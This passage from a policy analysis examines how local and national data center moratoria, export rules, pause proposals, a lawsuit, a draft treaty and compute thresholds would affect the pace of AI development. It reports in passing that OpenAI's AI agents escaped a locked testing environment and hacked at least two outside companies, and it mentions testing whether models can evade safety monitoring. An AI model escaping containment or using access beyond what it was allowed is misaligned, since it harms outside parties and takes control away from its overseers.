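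Moving abroad may save little time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If an American state imposes a one-year pause just before it would have approved a campus, a developer that waits can open it in about 36 months. A developer with an approved site in the UAE could open there about 14 months sooner, but one that needs 14 months to find land and get approval would save no time.

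A nationwide delay would have a different effect. In the same model, the United States ranks second of ten countries as a place to build, behind the UAE. A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

The Gulf states have money, energy and governments that can order utilities to serve data centers first. Announced projects include 5 GW in the UAE and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. But the war with Iran that began in February 2026 has disrupted ports and raised insurance costs, and Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's planned campus in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if a long war delayed construction by a year and raised costs, the UAE would fall from first to sixth.

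India has announced about 5 GW of very large projects and has low construction costs, but building there can be slow. Colt needed six years after buying land in Mumbai to begin operating a 100 MW data center. By comparison, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW of power in 13 months. The Nordic countries have cool weather and cheap electricity, which help Finland rank near the top of the model's ranking. They are far from many users, but that matters little for training.

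American export rules also affect where companies can take their chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to countries in several restricted groups, which include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters do not need this license for qualifying buyers in the last five countries that are headquartered in the United States, but must report the sales. Microsoft could therefore move a project from Wisconsin to Johor, Malaysia, more easily than a Malaysian company could buy the same chips.

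The rule also restricts the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it said it wanted to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips (BIS 2026). Exporters now need a license for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide companies headquartered in China with more computing than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. DayOne's Johor campus has computing power equal to about 584,000 H100s, though Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips there.

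This restriction is based on the company, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid it by renting in Thailand instead of Malaysia. Guidance from May 2026 had already confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses to obtain the chips themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Data centers that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies need a license by mid-February 2027 to continue. If Chinese customers have to leave, some of their space in Johor could go to American companies that lost sites at home.

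Enforcement will not be perfect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion in chips into China through Malaysia.

China is an unlikely destination for capacity that American communities refuse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it has more than enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make, so it is limited by its supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The January rule that allows some chip exports to China caps them, for each product, at half the amount that American customers receive. If American companies bought fewer of those chips because they had nowhere to install them, the cap on exports to China would fall too.

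## What this implies for proposals to pause AI

A pause on building data centers is a site-based restriction that leaves existing chips running. If Congress stopped construction in January 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep training new models in data centers that are already open. A pause on training stronger models would be a company-based restriction, which would apply whether a company's chips were in Tennessee or Johor. The company could still sell the models it already has.

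### What each proposal would stop

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a national bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would pause data center construction, although Sanders's office presents it as a pause on AI development. The House version followed in June and also covers expansions of existing data centers, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office. The pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive law to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers and protect communities and the environment, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026). Congress could take years to agree on such a law, so the pause might last far longer than most local ones. It may also never begin, because the bill is unlikely to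 advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

In "Pacing the Frontier," a letter published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter would not stop any development by itself. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz defends preparing early, arguing that companies and governments that have not laid the groundwork will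 either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and he recommends 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines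 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The testing rules may matter more than the wait. The government could block a training run as well as a release, a power that Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes as close to a license to train. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for research on stronger models. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward companies for making models safer. In their own essay, published the same day, OpenAI's leaders also supported shared limits on capability, but they named no waiting period or government role in enforcing those limits.

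The lawsuit in San Francisco asks for much more. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in state court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices and begins with the OpenAI break-ins. The plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own. The companies could presumably keep selling their current models.

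Some researchers want an international halt. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI more capable than people, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and track AI chips to detect violations. Unlike the lawsuit, the treaty would bind Chinese developers too, but the two rival governments would have to agree to it and let each other check compliance.

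### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that regulation ends up serving the companies it regulates, for instance because only large ones can afford to comply. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the leading companies want rules that would keep out new competitors.

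The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so a startup far behind the leaders would face no new costs. Anthropic also says that a stricter threshold it supports would probably catch more of its own models than other developers' models. These points weaken the charge but don't fully answer it. A challenger would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders, who would by then have years of experience with the regulator.

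The charge seems stronger against a license to train than against the waiting period. An agency that approves training runs gives established companies someone to lobby. A waiting period mostly burdens whoever is ahead, because only a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait.

In September, Sacks made the simpler objection that companies that want to slow down do not need the government's permission, as Bolt reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). The usual reply is that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the rest. Amodei considers even a six-week delay very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's conduct fits both arguments. It slowed down without a law, but its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the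 shortest one Amodei recommends for everybody.

Others think the companies are doing far too little. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that figure. But it suggests that a few weeks' delay may be small compared with the speed Anthropic has gained.

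Foreign competition limits how long an American pause could last. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A training pause that bound only American companies could therefore erase their lead within a year, unless export controls held Chinese developers back. Supporters of a longer pause need China to join, which is why they want a treaty.

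TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) raises a different objection to the construction bill, predicting that investment will go to allied countries such as Canada and Australia. It also criticizes the bill for citing industry leaders who supported a pause only if other countries joined, while not providing for diplomacy to bring those countries in. The bill's limits on exporting computing hardware are a partial answer. If they worked, Canada would have to adopt comparable safeguards before it could host the blocked projects using American chips.

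### How much time missing capacity buys

A loss of computing capacity is easier to compare with a legal waiting period after converting it into time. Suppose capacity multiplies by g each year, and restrictions leave a fraction f of it missing. What remains is 1 − f of the capacity there would have been. After T years of growth it has made up the gap, so

(1 − f) × g^T = 1, which gives T = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g).

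If capacity doubles each year, g is 2. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity, measured by chip performance, has recently grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year. When capacity grows faster, the same percentage loss causes a shorter delay.

| Share of capacity missing (%) | Delay if g = 2 (days) | Delay if g = 3.3 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 9 |
| 15 | 86 | 50 |
| 50 | 365 | 212 |

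SemiAnalysis's October count found that local restrictions were delaying 2.3 GW, a little under 4 percent of the 59 GW it expected the United States to add over 2026 and 2027. Losing that share would set capacity back by about three weeks if g is 2 and 12 days if g is 3.3. Counting the data centers that existed before 2026 would make both the share and the delay smaller.

State pauses could cause longer delays. The firm's forecasts for 2026 through 2028 add up to about 121 GW, and the 18 GW due in Texas in 2028 is 15 percent of that. If none of that Texas capacity opened by the end of 2028, the country would be roughly 50 to 86 days behind the forecast.

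These figures are rough, partly because gigawatts measure power rather than computing. New buildings tend to hold the newest chips, which do more work per watt, so losing 15 percent of the power could mean losing more than 15 percent of the computing. On the other hand, the formula treats the missing share as permanent, whereas the gap closes if the Texas campuses open in 2029.

The formula gives the expected answer for a national construction halt. If capacity would have doubled in a year but stays flat instead, the country ends the year with half the capacity it would have had, and the delay is one year. This assumes that the halt also stops buildings already under construction and that nobody upgrades the old ones. If companies could raise capacity by 20 percent by putting newer chips into existing buildings, 40 percent would be missing and the delay would be about nine months.

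Amodei's waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the older model. If a new model would make research 25 percent faster, a 90-day wait delays progress by about 18 days. If it would double the pace, the delay is 45 days, about the same as from losing 15 percent of capacity when g is 3.3. A company would face such a delay again with each much stronger model.

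### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A model's abilities also depend on how well its developer uses the chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had outpaced the growth in computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), though outsiders had assumed it used many more.

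By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations needs little of the world's computing capacity. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 30,000 H100s would finish the run in 100 days, drawing around 40 megawatts with servers and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Johor has nearly twenty times as much computing power as those chips.

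Refusing a gigawatt campus therefore does not keep the company from training another model of that size. The company would more likely run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. It might also delay a much larger training run, since the strongest unreleased models may need far more than 10^26 operations.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts. Kaplan points out that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.

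OpenAI's models show how much reinforcement learning after pretraining can add. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, so the gains still required computing power. Kaplan would also score models after training, check whether they can evade safety monitoring, and track how much AI is accelerating AI research.

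Algorithms can be added to the delay formula. If better methods multiply what each chip can achieve by a each year, effective capacity grows by g × a, and the delay becomes

T = −ln(1 − f) / (ln(g) + ln(a)).

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 3. With g at 3.3, losing 15 percent of capacity then delays progress by 26 days instead of 50. But this assumes that algorithms improve just as quickly with fewer chips. As Linch explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), AI assistance speeds up research work without supplying more chips, so experiments still share the same limited computing power. If algorithmic progress fell behind by as much as capacity did, the delay would be the full 50 days. The actual delay is probably between these two figures.

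Smaller training runs also make rules based on computing power easier to escape. California's Senate Bill 53 uses 10^26 operations as its threshold for a frontier model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

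An international halt has the same problem, because inspectors have to find every cluster of chips large enough to matter. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such scheme, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that governments could watch all the clusters able to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, secret projects become easier and the halt cannot last as long. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, not necessarily its strongest models. The relevant threshold is the computing that the dangerous abilities require, which may still be above 10^26. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 leaves a wide margin either way, but would also require inspectors to track much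 smaller clusters.

### Who could bind the leading developers?

A handful of companies train the most capable American models, so a rule on training would need to cover only those companies. Towns have almost no power over them. Suffolk County could help keep the Shoreham reactor shut because an evacuation plan needed the county's police, but an AI company refused by one town can train its model at another of its sites.

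Congress could bind all American developers at once. In September, neither Congress nor the president was rushing to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it would still need the president's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards and leave states mostly free to go further, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

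California has more power over AI development than any other state. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs nearby. California's courts have broad authority over companies headquartered in the state. Many of the people who design the models also work in California, so the state could regulate their research even if the chips they use are in Texas.

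AI companies could fairly easily move their headquarters out of California on paper. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 and kept much of its engineering in California. Moving the researchers would be much harder, because many of them could take a job with a nearby competitor instead. A company that left would also still have customers, and probably offices, in California. A threat to leave would carry more weight against a ban on frontier research than against required testing or a 60-day wait, because a ban would force a company to leave or give up its main business.

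A rule on research inside the state would also not cover developers based elsewhere. If California restricted only the companies based there, SpaceX, which is based in Texas, could gain on them. The state could avoid this by regulating sales, for example by requiring models to pass an outside test before companies could offer them to Californians. A developer in Texas would then have to comply or give up customers in the most populous state.

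The Supreme Court has left room for such rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. The Court refused to strike the law down merely because it affected business elsewhere. A California AI law could still fail if it favored California companies or conflicted with a federal statute. The state would also have a weaker case if it tried to stop a Texas company from training a model in Tennessee when nobody in California would use the model.

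The main gap in a rule on sale is that an AI company can profit from a model without selling it, by using it to build the next one. Foreign buyers could stop Monsanto's modified wheat because the company had no way to profit from it without them. To cover models that are never sold, a sale rule would have to require tests or waiting periods for a company's internal models as a condition of selling any model in the state, and companies would probably challenge that in court.

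California's existing law, Senate Bill 53, does not let the state stop a training run. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, partly because he thought it would regulate large models without regard to how people used them. According to Parekh, Amodei intends his principles to apply to state, federal and foreign laws, so a bill that gave a state agency power over training would have at least some support within the industry.

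The plaintiffs in the San Francisco lawsuit want a similar result without new legislation. They have to persuade a judge that a general statute on business practices lets a court decide how capable AI systems may become. That looks difficult, and a court might prefer a narrower order on, say, testing procedures. Even a complete victory would bind only the five developers named in the suit, not Chinese companies or other American ones.

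### Do local moratoria help a wider pause?

Supporters of a training pause can value a local moratorium even if the project moves elsewhere. A data center needs a vote at a town meeting, which gives residents something they can influence and puts them in touch with organizers. Training runs have no public hearing, and most people never learn that one has begun. Data centers also get politicians' attention, and governors who ran on tougher data center rules won in several large states in November 2026. The Sanders bill is an attempt to join concerns about electricity costs and unsafe AI, since it would halt construction until protections against both are in place.

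But many opponents of data centers want something that a developer can give them. A company that pays for its own power and uses little water may satisfy people worried about their bills and wells without making its models any less capable. In Texas, Hinojosa's stated conditions for ending a moratorium concern union labor, household bills and local consent, and a state could meet them all without restricting any model.

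One argument that local moratoria do harm is that they could push data centers abroad, where they are harder to inspect. Enforcing a training pause requires knowing where the chips are and what companies are doing with them. American officials can get a court order to inspect a data center in Ohio much more easily than one in the Gulf. A treaty could cover foreign data centers, but only in countries that joined it. Purser's warning about lost leverage is similar.

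A shortage of sites could also keep companies from getting more chips, which would give them a stronger reason to find methods that need fewer. Those methods would make a later limit on computing power harder to enforce. Kaplan warns of a related problem with a cap on pretraining alone, which could push companies toward smaller models with heavier training afterward, and these might be less safe.

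So far the harm to oversight looks small. Most of the refused projects that reporters could follow stayed on the same site or moved a short distance, and Congress can still regulate a campus that moves from Wisconsin to another state. The United States also keeps some control over chips abroad, since its export rules can attach conditions to them. The risk would grow if several large states imposed moratoria at once and developers with urgent deadlines went overseas.

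The political benefit is harder to measure. Polls and ballot results show that many Americans dislike data centers, but they provide little evidence of whether the same voters would support stopping a training run. A better test may come in 2027, if members of Congress who campaigned against data centers have to vote on limits for the companies that use them.
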